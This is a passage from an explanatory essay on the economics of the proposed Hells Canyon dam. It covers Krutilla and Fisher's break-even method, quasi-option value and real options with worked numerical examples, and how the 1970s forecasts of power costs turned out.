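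Postponing the dam by a year saves a year's interest on its cost and keeps the canyon's benefits for that year, but gives up a year of the dam's benefits. If the loss is greater than the gain, waiting is a mistake. If the gain is greater, it will be greater still in every later year, so the planner should never build. Fisher and his co-authors therefore concluded that the project should go ahead "immediately, if at all", and compared the total with the dam built at once to the total with no further development.

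By this reasoning, the examiner's plan to license the dams but delay construction could not be the best choice, because the planner in the model already knows both trends and learns nothing by waiting.

They tested High Mountain Sheep because it was more profitable than a smaller pair of dams at Pleasant Valley and Low Mountain Sheep. A still higher dam would have backed water up against the existing dams and reduced their output. The examiner had recommended a smaller pair of dams, and a smaller project might pass the test even if the most profitable one fails, because it might flood less of the canyon for each dollar it earns.

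### The break-even method

The comparison required a total value for the canyon, which nobody had. Economists could estimate the value of recreation but not, for example, the value of keeping rare material for scientific research. *Natural Resource Damages* (2011) explains that values that do not depend on visiting a place, such as existence value, are generally much harder to measure than those that do.

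Krutilla and his colleagues therefore turned the problem round. They asked how large the canyon's benefit would have to be in its first year for the canyon to be worth as much as the dam:

break-even benefit = present value of the dam / present value of a first-year dollar of preservation

A first-year dollar here means a stream of benefits that starts at $1 a year and grows at the same rate as the canyon's benefits. If economists can measure enough benefits to exceed the break-even figure, they don't need to measure the rest.

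In the main case, the discount rate is 9 percent and technical progress in power generation is 4 percent a year. Willingness to pay for a visit grows at 5 percent a year. The number of visits people want to make grows at 10 percent a year until the canyon reaches capacity in year 20, and more slowly after that. At these rates, the dam has a present value of $13,809,000. Each dollar of first-year preservation benefit, together with its growth in later years, has a present value of $172.35. Preservation therefore breaks even with the dam if its first-year benefit is $13,809,000 / $172.35, or $80,122.

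### Why the dam was worth only $13.8 million

The conventional figure of $2.9 million a year for fifty years, discounted at 9 percent, has a present value of about $32 million. Technical progress accounts for the difference.

A conventional study assumed that the alternative steam plant would keep the technology of the construction date for the dam's whole life. But the cost of steam power had been falling by about 4.5 percent a year for two decades. Krutilla and Cicchetti built continued progress into the comparison in two ways. First, they assumed that a steam plant lasts thirty years and is then replaced with an up-to-date one. With technical progress of 4 percent a year, the replacement costs less than a third as much. Second, they assumed that newer plants gradually take over the old plant's work before it is replaced. In their model, a new plant starts at 90 percent of full-time operation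 and loses 3 percentage points a year, and the lost hours are priced at the lower cost of the newer plants.

These changes had little effect on the gross value of the dam's power, which the conventional method overstated by only 7 to 8 percent at the main-case rates. But because the dam's power cost almost as much as the steam plant's, the changes cut the dam's net value by about half.

The authors took their range for technical progress, 3 to 5 percent, from 1950 to 1968 records of steam plants, most of which burned fossil fuel. They expected nuclear reactors to dominate in the future and assumed that progress would reduce costs at least as much. They included the cost of dealing with waste heat from reactors but not the unknown cost of disposing of radioactive waste.

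### Why a first-year dollar was worth $172

At a 9 percent discount rate, a dollar a year forever, with no growth, has a present value of $11.11. A dollar of first-year benefits from preserving Hells Canyon is worth over fifteen times as much because of how Cicchetti modelled demand.

He drew demand as a straight line from the highest price anyone would pay for a visit down to the number of visits people would make if the canyon were free. The area of the triangle under this line is the canyon's yearly benefit. In the main case, the highest price rises by 5 percent a year, with income, and the number of visits at a price of zero rises by 10 percent a year. The benefit therefore grows by 15.5 percent a year (1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155), and after twenty years it is about eighteen times its original size.

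At that point the canyon is full, meaning that one more visitor would spoil it for the others. In the model, the number of visits then stops growing, and the places go to the people who value them most. Demand keeps growing, but more and more slowly, until in year 50 it grows only as fast as the population. From year 20 on, the canyon's value rises mainly because each place becomes more valuable.

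The first twenty years contribute only about $39 of the $172, while nearly $50 comes from after year 50, when the dam is no longer part of the comparison. Most of the canyon's value therefore depends on willingness to pay growing at 5 percent for a very long time. Using the same 50-year horizon for the canyon as for the dam would raise the break-even figure only to about $110,000.

The authors knew that steady growth rates can produce absurd results over such periods, so they checked their own projections. Neither the implied price of a visit nor the canyon's yearly benefit was absurd. In the final year, the price was the same share of income as a fee of about $10 was when they wrote. The yearly benefit was 0.4 millionths of national output, compared with 500 millionths in 1968 for the revenue of the companies that wanted to build the dam.

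The assumption about capacity is harder to believe. If the assumed 6.7-fold growth in visits over twenty years applied to the 84,000 days of streamside recreation expected at the start, the canyon would have to take about 565,000 recreation days a year, or an average of roughly 1,500 visitors a day, and still count as uncrowded. But halving the capacity would raise the break-even figure only to about $125,000. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed a workable measure of capacity among the problems that most needed research.

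### What the recreation was worth

The wildlife agencies of Oregon and Idaho had surveyed recreation in the canyon with the Forest Service, while an observer for the dam's applicants looked on. The economists multiplied the expected number of days of each activity by a value per day:

| Recreation lost to the dam | Visitor-days, first year | Value per day | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamside recreation, such as angling | 84,000 | $5 | $420,000 |
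| Big-game hunting | 7,000 | $25 | $175,000 |
| Upland bird hunting | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Lower quality of the hunting that remains | 29,000 | $10 | $290,000 |
| Total | | | $895,000 |

The total is about eleven times the break-even figure of $80,122. It is also less than a third of $2.9 million, so a conventional comparison of yearly benefits would have favoured the dam.

The $895,000 depends partly on forecasts. The survey found about 47,000 visitor-days of streamside use in 1969, but the economists used a projection of 84,000 for 1976, around the time the dam would have started operating. They also projected that the remaining hunting would rise from 18,000 days to 29,000. With the 1969 figures, the total is about $600,000, still more than seven times the break-even figure.

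The values per day are weaker evidence. Nobody had systematically studied what visitors to the canyon would pay, so the economists chose plausible figures, which they considered conservative, after looking at what people paid for private fishing and hunting rights. Almost a third of the total comes from a judgment that a reservoir would reduce the value of a day's hunting nearby by $10. In the main case, though, these figures could be very wrong without changing the result. Preserving the canyon would still be worth more than damming it if a day's fishing were worth 50 cents and the other values fell in proportion.

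The total also left out sightseeing flights, hikers on two of the trails, and damage to fish outside the reservoir area. It included nothing for existence value or option value, so preservation came out ahead without them. The figures for the dam also left out the value of boating and swimming on the reservoir. Fisher and his co-authors said that facilities for large crowds there would cost more than they were worth.

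### How far the result depends on the rates

The authors recalculated the break-even figure with different rates. At a discount rate of 9 percent, they reported these effects:

| Assumption | Change | Effect on break-even figure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in willingness to pay | 4% to 5% | 39–49% |
| Yearly technical progress in power generation | 4% to 5% | 25% |
| Years until the canyon is full | 20 to 25 | 30–40% |
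| Yearly growth in visits before then | 10% to 12.5% | −4% to +7% |
| Years until demand grows only with population | 40 to 50 | 3% |

Faster growth in visits makes little difference because, under the calculation's assumptions, the canyon would also reach its visitor capacity sooner. Growth in willingness to pay matters most because it continues after that.

The discount rate, which analysts of dams usually fought over, hardly matters within the range tested. With the other main-case rates unchanged, the break-even figure is $70,363 at 8 percent and $80,888 at 10 percent. A higher rate reduces the value of the canyon's distant benefits, but it also reduces the net value of the dam. But at the much lower rate that federal agencies used, 3⅛ percent, the canyon's total value would be infinite, because benefits growing at 5 percent would grow faster than they were discounted.

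In the published combinations, the break-even figure never exceeds $147,422, about a sixth of the measured value of recreation. Fisher and colleagues concluded that the result was not sensitive to the chosen values "within a reasonable range". That is correct for the range they tried, but they never let willingness to pay grow by less than 4 percent a year, so the table gives little evidence about what happens if it doesn't grow at all.

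### Taking away one premise at a time

A harder test is to drop each premise completely, which neither article did. The figures below are new calculations from the articles' published numbers, at a discount rate of 9 percent. The benchmark for each is the $895,000 of measured recreation.

| Growth in the canyon's yearly benefit | Break-even with 4% technical progress | Break-even without technical progress |
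|---|---|---|
| As in the main case | $80,122 | about $185,000 |
| 5% a year for ever | about $526,000 | about $1.2 million |
| None | about $1.24 million | about $2.9 million |

The result depends on growth in the canyon's benefits. Without technical progress, the dam is worth the full $32 million. Dividing by $172.35 gives a break-even first-year benefit of about $185,000, and the canyon's estimated benefit is still nearly five times that. If the canyon's benefits don't grow, however, each dollar of first-year benefit is worth only $11.11. Matching even the dam's reduced value of $13,809,000 then takes a first-year benefit of about $1.24 million, which is more than the canyon's estimated benefit.

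The canyon's benefit does not have to grow nearly as fast as the paper assumed for preservation to match the dam. If the benefit grows at a constant rate *a* forever and the discount rate is *i*, the paper's formula makes each dollar of first-year benefit worth (1 + a)/(i − a). To match the dam, this must equal the dam's value divided by the canyon's first-year benefit, $13,809,000 / $895,000, or about 15.4, which requires growth of about 2.4 percent a year. Without technical progress in power generation, the canyon would need about 6 percent. The case for preservation therefore does not depend on technical progress if one accepts the paper's forecast of demand, but progress matters a great deal if one expects demand to grow more slowly.

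In the middle row of the table, growth of 5 percent a year comes entirely from rising willingness to pay, with no increase in visits, which matches Krutilla's premise that relative value rises. This growth is enough to favor preserving the canyon if technical progress is included, but the dam is favored if it is not. The canyon's large margin in the main case comes from adding 10 percent growth in outdoor recreation, which is a forecast about American leisure in the late twentieth century rather than a general claim about unique places.

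In the calculation, irreversibility means that the planner must choose one use for ever. If the planner could remove the dam, restore the canyon and get the construction money back, the two uses could be compared one year at a time. The dam would start out worth $2.9 million a year and the canyon $0.9 million. If the canyon's benefits grew at 15.5 percent a year, they would overtake the dam's in the ninth year even without technical progress, so the best plan would be to build the dam and then remove it. In reality, removing the dam would not recover its $257 million cost, and eight years of power would not repay it. Because the spending is permanent as well as the flooding, a planner who expected such rapid growth would have had a reason not to build even if the canyon could recover perfectly.

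### Criticism of the paper

The article drew comments, and Fisher and colleagues published ten pages of "Further Discussion" in the *American Economic Review* in 1974. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) recalled that economists had raised two contradictory objections to the group's work of the 1970s. Some said that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Others said that nothing is, because with enough effort people can either restore a natural place or find something else that satisfies them as well. The second view was probably more common.

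The answer to the first objection was Krutilla's point about substitutes. A power company that burns coal instead of building a dam also uses up a resource permanently, but coal is far easier to replace than a canyon. The second objection depends partly on whether restoration works and partly on how close the substitutes are. Fisher added that an irreversible decision can still be the right one.

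Substitutes also complicate the figures themselves. The economists valued the dam only at its saving over the next best power plant. Consistency required valuing the canyon only at its advantage over the next best place to fish or hunt. They acknowledged this and gave the matching formula: the canyon's net benefit equals its gross benefit, minus the gross benefit of the alternative recreation, plus the cost of providing that alternative. They then assumed that the last two terms cancel. They reasoned that similar wild areas were already crowded or rationed, so displaced visitors would spread out over ordinary recreation, where an extra day costs about as much to provide as it is worth.

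If an angler could drive to another river and enjoy the day almost as much, the true loss is much less than $5. In the main case, preservation is still the better choice as long as visitors would lose at least 9 cents of every dollar of value. If they would lose 20 cents, the measured benefit drops to $179,000. That is still more than twice the break-even figure but just short of the $185,000 needed without technical progress, so the case for preservation depends on both trends when there are good substitutes.

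Another choice lowered the estimated value of preserving the canyon. The economists measured what visitors would pay to keep it wild, rather than what they would have to receive to give it up willingly, which is normally a larger amount. Krutilla and Cicchetti noted that courts had begun to let members of the public sue over damage to shared resources, and thought this might make compensation the proper measure in future cases.

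The 5 percent growth in willingness to pay is the most important number in the calculation and the least secure. It was based on the growth of income and on how strongly demand for such recreation responded to income. In the formula for relative value, income growth of 2.5 percent a year with a fixed supply of canyons yields 5 percent only if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If the elasticity is 1, relative value rises at 2.5 percent, barely above the 2.4 percent required if visits do not grow.

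Smith's model supported the direction of the trend on weaker assumptions but did not give a figure for Hells Canyon. He thought the assumptions should be examined closely because the government might have to decide the future of as many as 2,000 tracts of public land within ten to fifteen years. He also pointed out that Krutilla and Cicchetti had left irreversibility out of their account of prices. Developing a wild place permanently reduces the supply and raises the value of those that remain. The growth rate for one canyon therefore depends partly on what happens to the others, and studies that each treated that rate as fixed would together underestimate the cost of developing them all.

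Krutilla and Cicchetti treated their work as a first attempt. They put growth in willingness to pay near the top of their list for further research, and warned that in closer cases the choice of rates could decide the outcome. Fisher and his co-authors also acknowledged that they had used expected benefits and assumed a planner who is indifferent to risk, although early research suggested that uncertainty should count against development. By 1983, Fisher and Krutilla's *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* treated uncertainty, along with irreversibility, as one of the theory's two key concepts.

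## Irreversible decisions when more will be learned later

Krutilla's planner knew both trends in advance, so the freedom to build the dam later had no value. In 1974 that freedom became the basis of a second argument for preservation, which applies when the forecasts might be wrong and the planner will later learn whether they were. This argument holds even if nobody expects the canyon's value to rise.

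*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated matters of chance as certain. Henry (1974) reached the same basic result in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* and in a second article that year. In *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, Costello and Kolstad (2015) trace the idea partly to the proposal to dam the Snake River, which they say had passed a benefit-cost test. The proposal passed the conventional studies' tests but did not pass Krutilla's. The theory itself grew out of Arrow's earlier work on investments that a firm cannot undo.

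### Two periods and one irreversible step

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the 1974 model in a simple form. A planner decides what fraction of a tract of wild land to develop now, d₁, and how much more to develop later, d₂. Development is permanent, so neither d₁ nor d₂ can be negative. The land yields a benefit B₁(d₁) now and B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) later. Each benefit includes what the developed part produces and what the wild part is worth. The planner knows B₁, but B₂ depends on an unknown, θ, such as the medical value of a plant that grows there.

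Benefits rise or fall in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. The planner is also not averse to risk and wants the highest total benefit on average. Arrow and Fisher wanted a result that did not depend on caution, since a cautious planner might leave the canyon undeveloped just to avoid risk.

Suppose the planner leaves the land wild in the first period. If no news will arrive, the planner has to make the second choice on averages:

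V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Here E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. If the planner will learn θ before the second choice, the order of the two operations changes. The planner picks the better use for each value of θ, and the average comes afterwards:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V*(0), the value of preserving at first when the planner will later learn θ, minus the value when the planner won't. It is the gain from being able to use later information, which is possible only if the planner has not already developed. It can't be negative, because a planner who learns θ can still choose the option that had the higher expected benefit beforehand. Developing at once is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] with or without learning, because it leaves the planner no later choice. The prospect of learning therefore either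 strengthens the case for preserving over developing immediately or leaves it unchanged.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that planners will learn more about θ whether or not they develop the land. This is independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, which comes only from developing the land.

### A worked example

Suppose a dam yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. The wild canyon yields 6 in the first period. In the second, it yields either 30, with probability 0.3, or 2, with probability 0.7. Its expected benefit in the second period is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 10.4.

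| Plan | Now | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preserve, with no news | 6 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
| Preserve, learn, then choose | 6 | 16 | 22 |

An analyst doing a conventional study would compare 20 with 16.4 and recommend the dam. But if the planner will know the canyon's value before the second period, the planner can build the dam if that value is low and collect 10 instead of 2. The average later benefit becomes 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, and waiting is worth 22. Quasi-option value is 22 − 16.4 = 5.6, which is enough to reverse the decision.

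Arrow and Fisher described this quantity as a tax on development. An analyst who ignores future learning can still reach the right decision by subtracting 5.6 from the value of building, which leaves 14.4 to compare with 16.4. The same 5.6 is the increase in what the dam must yield in the first period to justify building now, from 6.4 without learning to 12 with it.

A dam that yielded 13 now would pass that test, so the planner should build it even though the loss is permanent and more will be learned later. Arrow and Fisher accepted such cases. They wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of development, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

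In this example the canyon's average value rises from 6 to 10.4, but waiting can be the better choice even when the average doesn't rise. Suppose the canyon yields 8 now and later yields either 36, with a chance of 0.2, or 1, with a chance of 0.8. Its average stays at 8, below the dam's 10 in both periods. Waiting, and then building the dam only if the canyon turns out to yield 1, is worth 8 + 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 10 = 23.2 on average, against 20 for building the dam now. Unlike Krutilla's argument, which relied on the trend in values, this one relies on how widely the possible values are spread.

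By waiting, the planner in the first example gives up 4 units of benefit in the first period and gains 6 units on average later. Discounting can reverse the result, making building better again if a later unit counts for less than two-thirds of a present one. News expected in several decades is therefore worth much less to the planner than news expected in a few years.

### How large the value is in practice

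Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a wild relative of corn found in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Ordinary corn has to be planted every year, but this plant is perennial and resists several virus diseases. They considered a planner who does not yet know whether preserving the area will lead to a better crop. They assumed a 25 percent chance of any benefit to corn growers, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing the land would pay, up to $7 billion.

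On average, later development was worth $3.11 billion and later preservation $0.76 billion. Quasi-option value was still $328 million, so development in the first period had to be worth at least that much more than preservation to be justified. The probabilities are assumptions, and the calculation shows only that quasi-option value can be large even when the averages heavily favour development.

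Estimates for real places are scarce. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on benefit-cost analysis, reports a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than how to count the benefits to people outside the country and how fast the relative value of a shrinking forest rises. Albers and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study. In these forests, then, Krutilla's first case for preservation mattered more than the second.

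### What the figure of 5.6 measures

A. Myrick Freeman, an environmental economist, questioned in 1984 whether quasi-option value is always positive. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving. For the dam that yields 13 in the first period, building is worth 23 and waiting is worth 22, so the net benefit of preserving is −1, but quasi-option value is still 5.6.

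They agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit of the canyon, like fishing or existence value, that an analyst can estimate and add to the total. An analysis that already allows the planner to wait and learn gives the right answer of 22, and adding 5.6 to it would count the gain from learning twice. The 5.6 correction is only for studies that replace uncertain quantities with their averages.

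A research programme that would reveal the canyon's value is worth at most 2 to the planner. The best plan without news is to build, which is worth 20, while waiting is worth 22 if news will arrive. The figure of 5.6 is larger because it assumes that the planner will preserve the canyon in the first period with or without news.

Economists later defined Weisbrod's option value more narrowly, as the most that possible visitors would pay now to guarantee access minus the average surplus they would get from it. Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting a rafting trip worth $40 more than its price, so the average surplus is $20. If the person would pay $23 now to keep the trip available, option value is $3. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, attributes this premium to risk aversion, and economists now generally agree that it can be negative. Quasi-option value doesn't require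 risk aversion, but it is zero if nobody will ever learn more about the canyon.

### Real options

Business economists reached a similar idea by studying investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the fact that a firm can't get its money back from most investments but can usually delay them. In 1994 he and Avinash Dixit published a book that treats such an investment as a real option, by analogy with a call option in finance. The owner of a call option has the right, but no obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory likewise has the right to exchange money for the factory's future profits, and it gives up that right when it builds.

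Their standard example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building now has a net present value of 600, so the firm would build under the usual rule. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of 773. The option to wait is therefore worth the difference, 173.

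Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this is the same as quasi-option value. The firm benefits only if it both waits and learns the price. He put the canyon's benefits into the Dixit-Pindyck formulas and obtained the expression for quasi-option value. If he was right, environmental economists could use the much larger body of results on financial options.

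Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. The canyon example shows what goes wrong. The Dixit-Pindyck value compares the best plan for someone who can wait and learn with the best plan for someone who must build now or never:

max(20, 22) − max(20, 16.4) = 2

Fisher's derivation cancelled the first-period benefits from both sides. That works only if the best first step is the same on both sides, and here it is to wait in one case and build in the other. Mensink and Requate split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and the gain or loss from postponing without any news. Here, quasi-option value is 5.6 and postponing without news loses 20 − 16.4 = 3.6, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 2. In the widget example, quasi-option value is 227 and postponing without news loses about 55,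 which leaves a Dixit-Pindyck value of 173. Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that both values lead to the same decision if the analyst uses each one correctly. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the planner should wait. The analyst must compare quasi-option value with the dam's advantage in a now-or-never choice, which is 3.6 in the first canyon example, and may first have to add what Traeger called simple option value. This is the value of being able to build later even if no news arrives. It is zero in the first example. In the second, where the canyon's average stays at 8, it is 2, because even without news a planner who spares the canyon now would choose the dam's 10 over the canyon's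 8 in the second period. Adding the quasi-option value of 5.2 gives 7.2, which exceeds the dam's advantage of 4, so the planner should wait.

The names are still easy to confuse. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the amount by which the expected benefits of waiting exceed those of the better of the two immediate commitments. In the canyon example, that definition gives 2, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value.

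### Partial development and Epstein's condition

News is useful only if it could change what the planner does. If the canyon's later value were either 30 or 12, the planner would keep it in both cases, so quasi-option value would be zero despite the uncertainty. Graham-Tomasi likewise found, in a model with many periods, that the prospect of better information leads to more preservation only if some possible findings would favour preserving and others developing.

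The all-or-nothing choice is a stronger restriction. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 what can happen when the first step can vary in size. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates his condition. Let x be the size of today's step, π the planner's beliefs at the time of the second choice, and J(x, π) the best average result the planner can then expect. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, because some news will be very good and some very bad. The condition concerns the slope of J in x, which is how much a slightly larger step today changes the later result. If that slope is a concave function of π, its average across spread-out beliefs is lower than its value at the middle belief, and the planner should take a step no larger than with poorer information. If it is convex, the step should be no smaller.

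The canyon example satisfies the condition for less development. Let x be the fraction of the canyon the planner dams, and m the value the planner expects the whole canyon to have later. If m is above 10, the planner will wish to have kept the canyon, and the slope is 10 − m. If m is below 10, the planner will dam the rest anyway, and the slope is zero. Without news, m is 10.4, so damming the canyon now costs 0.4 in the second period. With news, it costs 20 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, an average of 6. The difference, 5.6, is the quasi-option value.

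Epstein's example of a firm shows how the prospect of learning can favour a larger permanent commitment. The firm buys machines now and hires workers later, once it knows the price of its product. If workers can replace machines easily enough, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If they can't, it buys more, because a firm with too few machines could not take full advantage of a high price. The purchase is permanent, but it makes the later choice of how many workers to hire more valuable.

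Economists dispute how often such reversals happen. Graham-Tomasi states that, without further restrictions, the correction can have either sign, because a flexible position has costs of its own. Narain and colleagues defend the original result. They point out that some conditions earlier economists had called necessary are only sufficient, so the result can hold without them. They also argue that a smaller first step is not always the more flexible one, which removes one apparent exception. They accept two real exceptions but judge them special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by Resources for the Future, gives one general case in which the result fails, when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

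The most common complication with land is that it can be divided. A planner who floods only part of a canyon may do better than one who builds the full dam or waits. Suppose that a smaller dam floods half the canyon but yields 8 of the full dam's 10 units, because it uses the best site, and that the wild half keeps half the canyon's value. The first period yields 8 + 3 = 11. If the canyon's value turns out high, the planner keeps the wild half and gets 8 + 15 = 23. If it turns out low, the planner floods the rest and gets 10. The expected total is 11 + 0.3 × 23 + 0.7 × 10 = 24.9, more than either the full dam or waiting. Fisher and Krutilla proved that, under their assumptions, a planner who expects to learn more should preserve a larger fraction of such an area, though not necessarily all of it.

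### When only building brings the news

Freeman's second objection was that the relevant information may come only from development. J. R. Miller and F. Lad made the same point independently. Suppose the planner can discover the canyon's value only by damming it. A planner who waits then learns nothing, and one who builds learns the value too late to save the canyon, so quasi-option value is zero. Waiting is worth 16.4 and building is worth 20, so building is the better choice, as it was in the conventional study.

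The result changes if a small project can supply the news. Suppose that damming a fraction f of the canyon reveals the value of the rest, and that benefits are proportional to area. The first period yields 10f + 6(1 − f). Later the planner keeps the remaining canyon if its value is high and dams it if the value is low. The total works out as

22 − 2f

A trial on a tenth of the canyon is therefore worth 21.8, and a trial on half is worth 21. Both are worth more than the full dam, at 20, or leaving the whole canyon alone, at 16.4. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, as Freeman said, but in this example the full dam is the best first step only if the trial has to be as large as the dam.

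Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman's conclusions depend on his assumption that any development, however small, brings all the information. They noted that under more realistic assumptions, an intermediate amount of development might be best. How much a planner has to build to learn is a question of fact, and the answer differs from one project to another.

They also doubted that dependent learning is the usual case. It applies to oil off the California coast, where the uncertainty is about the benefits of development and a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities. In most disputes over wild land, they argued, the uncertainty is about the benefits of preservation or the environmental costs of development, and scientists can study those without developing the land. Biologists who want to know whether a plant has medical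 uses need its habitat to remain, so preservation may itself produce information. The research still costs money, and a planner should fund it only if the information is worth the cost.

Hells Canyon had examples of both kinds of learning. The region would find out whether nuclear power was cheap without building another dam on the Snake. But Idaho Power learned how badly its net for young salmon worked only after it had built Brownlee Dam. This was too late for the fish above Brownlee, though still in time to inform the decision on High Mountain Sheep. One dam can therefore serve as a trial for the next if the sites are similar and the planner does not approve all the dams at once.

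### Irreversible costs on both sides

In the canyon model, only development is irreversible. A planner who preserves the canyon and regrets it loses one period of electricity and can then build the dam. Many protective policies, however, also commit resources permanently. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example. Warming may cause irreversible damage, but a government that replaces power stations to prevent it cannot recover the money if warming turns out mild. Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck included both kinds of irreversibility in models of climate policy. The lasting build-up of greenhouse gases is a reason to act early, but there is also a reason to wait for better science, because money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered.

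Neither reason always outweighs the other, as a small example shows. Suppose that equipment to cut emissions costs 10 and has no other use. There is an even chance that warming will be severe, in which case the equipment is worth buying even late. A government that waits to find out avoids a wasted purchase half the time, but if warming is severe, it suffers lasting damage during the delay. If that damage is 8, waiting costs 0.5 × (10 + 8) = 9 on average, less than the 10 it costs to act now. If the damage is 12, waiting costs 11 on average, and the government should act at once.

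Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, worked out the general rule for pollution, where doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. Cleaning up a lake may not bring back its trout if a less desirable species has taken their place. An authority that controls pollution too early can allow it again later, but one that acts too late may lose the trout for good. The correction for future learning is the value of the new information to an authority that has acted, minus its value to one that has not. It is positive and favours protection when protection leaves more choices open, but negative and favours delay when protection mostly spends money that cannot be recovered and the damage would heal anyway.

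Surveys suggest that ordinary people also see value in waiting to learn more, both before committing to environmental protection and before taking irreversible steps. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about a plan to clean up Clear Lake in Iowa, according to the OECD chapter. On average, respondents wanted compensation equal to more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup if they had to commit to it now instead of taking another year to learn more. In Sardinia, Strazzera and colleagues told respondents that scientists could still learn more about a coastal wetland, and those respondents would pay more for plans that avoided irreversible steps.

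The cost of delay can also be close to zero. Costello and Kolstad studied mining with the Pebble Mine in mind, a proposed copper and gold mine near a major salmon fishery in Alaska. Ore left in the ground can still be mined later. In the standard theory of exhaustible resources, its price rises just fast enough to make a typical owner indifferent between mining now and mining later. If the owner expects the mine's environmental costs to be the same as elsewhere, any uncertainty about them is a reason to wait until they are known. Delaying a dam, by contrast, loses electricity every year, so the uncertainty has to be large enough to justify the loss.

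### What later generations will want

The planner may not know what people will care about later. The canyon's later value could be 30 if the next generation loves wild rivers and 2 if it has little use for them. The arithmetic doesn't change, so waiting is still worth 22. The next generation then makes the second choice itself, knowing its own preferences.

Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, asked whether such uncertainty is a reason to conserve more in general. In their first model, society uses up a fixed stock of something, such as oil, and values only what it consumes. At an unknown date, preferences change for good. With probability q, the resource becomes more valuable by a proportion α, and otherwise it becomes less valuable by a proportion β. The average change is

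Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

If people are equally likely to value the resource 50 percent more or 50 percent less in the future, Γ is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and society should use the resource as fast as if preferences were certain never to change. Uncertainty about later generations' preferences is a reason to conserve more only if Γ is above 1, meaning that those generations are expected to value the resource more on average. If Γ is below 1, society should use the resource faster.

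The apparent conflict with Arrow and Fisher arises because the news in this model doesn't change the best course of action. After preferences change, society still has only one use for the oil, and the best way to spread the remaining stock over time is the same whether people value it highly or not. In the canyon example, the planner has two uses for the land and chooses between them based on the news.

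Their second model is closer to the case of a canyon, because people also value the stock that remains, as they value a forest or a landscape. The possible change in preferences affects only that value. Society then keeps some of the stock forever, and what it learns about preferences does affect how much. The possibility of change can lead society to keep either more or less than it would if preferences were fixed. When the chance that people will value the stock more is small, the best plan is to keep less. Respect for the unknown wishes of later generations therefore does not by itself determine how much to preserve.

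In the canyon example, leaving the canyon wild shifts benefits from the present generation to its successors. The present generation gives up 4 units, whatever happens next. Its successors gain 6 on average, because they get either a canyon worth 30 or the same 10 from a dam that they would have had anyway. The net gain of 2 assumes that the planner gives a unit of benefit the same weight in both generations.

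## How the forecasts about power costs and natural areas turned out

The Hells Canyon calculation included two forecasts. One was that steam power would get 3 to 5 percent cheaper every year, gradually reducing the dam's advantage, and the other was that the canyon would become more valuable as visits and incomes grew. The steam power forecast proved wrong within a few years. The forecast of visits was much too high, and economists' estimates of how fast the value of each visit rises still differ by a factor of about four.

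### Power costs after 1970

Krutilla and Cicchetti projected that steam power costs would keep falling. The earlier fall had come partly from cheaper plants and partly from plants that used less fuel, but fuel efficiency had nearly stopped improving when they wrote. By the 1960s the average American steam plant turned about a third of its fuel's heat into electricity, and the average has improved little since, because hotter and higher-pressure steam wears out boilers. Fuel prices then rose, and after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 American utilities were paying roughly twice as much for coal as in 1970, adjusted for inflation.

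The cost of building nuclear reactors rose several-fold during the 1970s and 1980s, although nuclear power had been expected to continue the progress. The Washington Public Power Supply System, one of the two groups that wanted to dam the canyon, started five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. At the end of the century nuclear energy met about 8 percent of American energy needs, far below the forecasts that Justice Douglas had cited.

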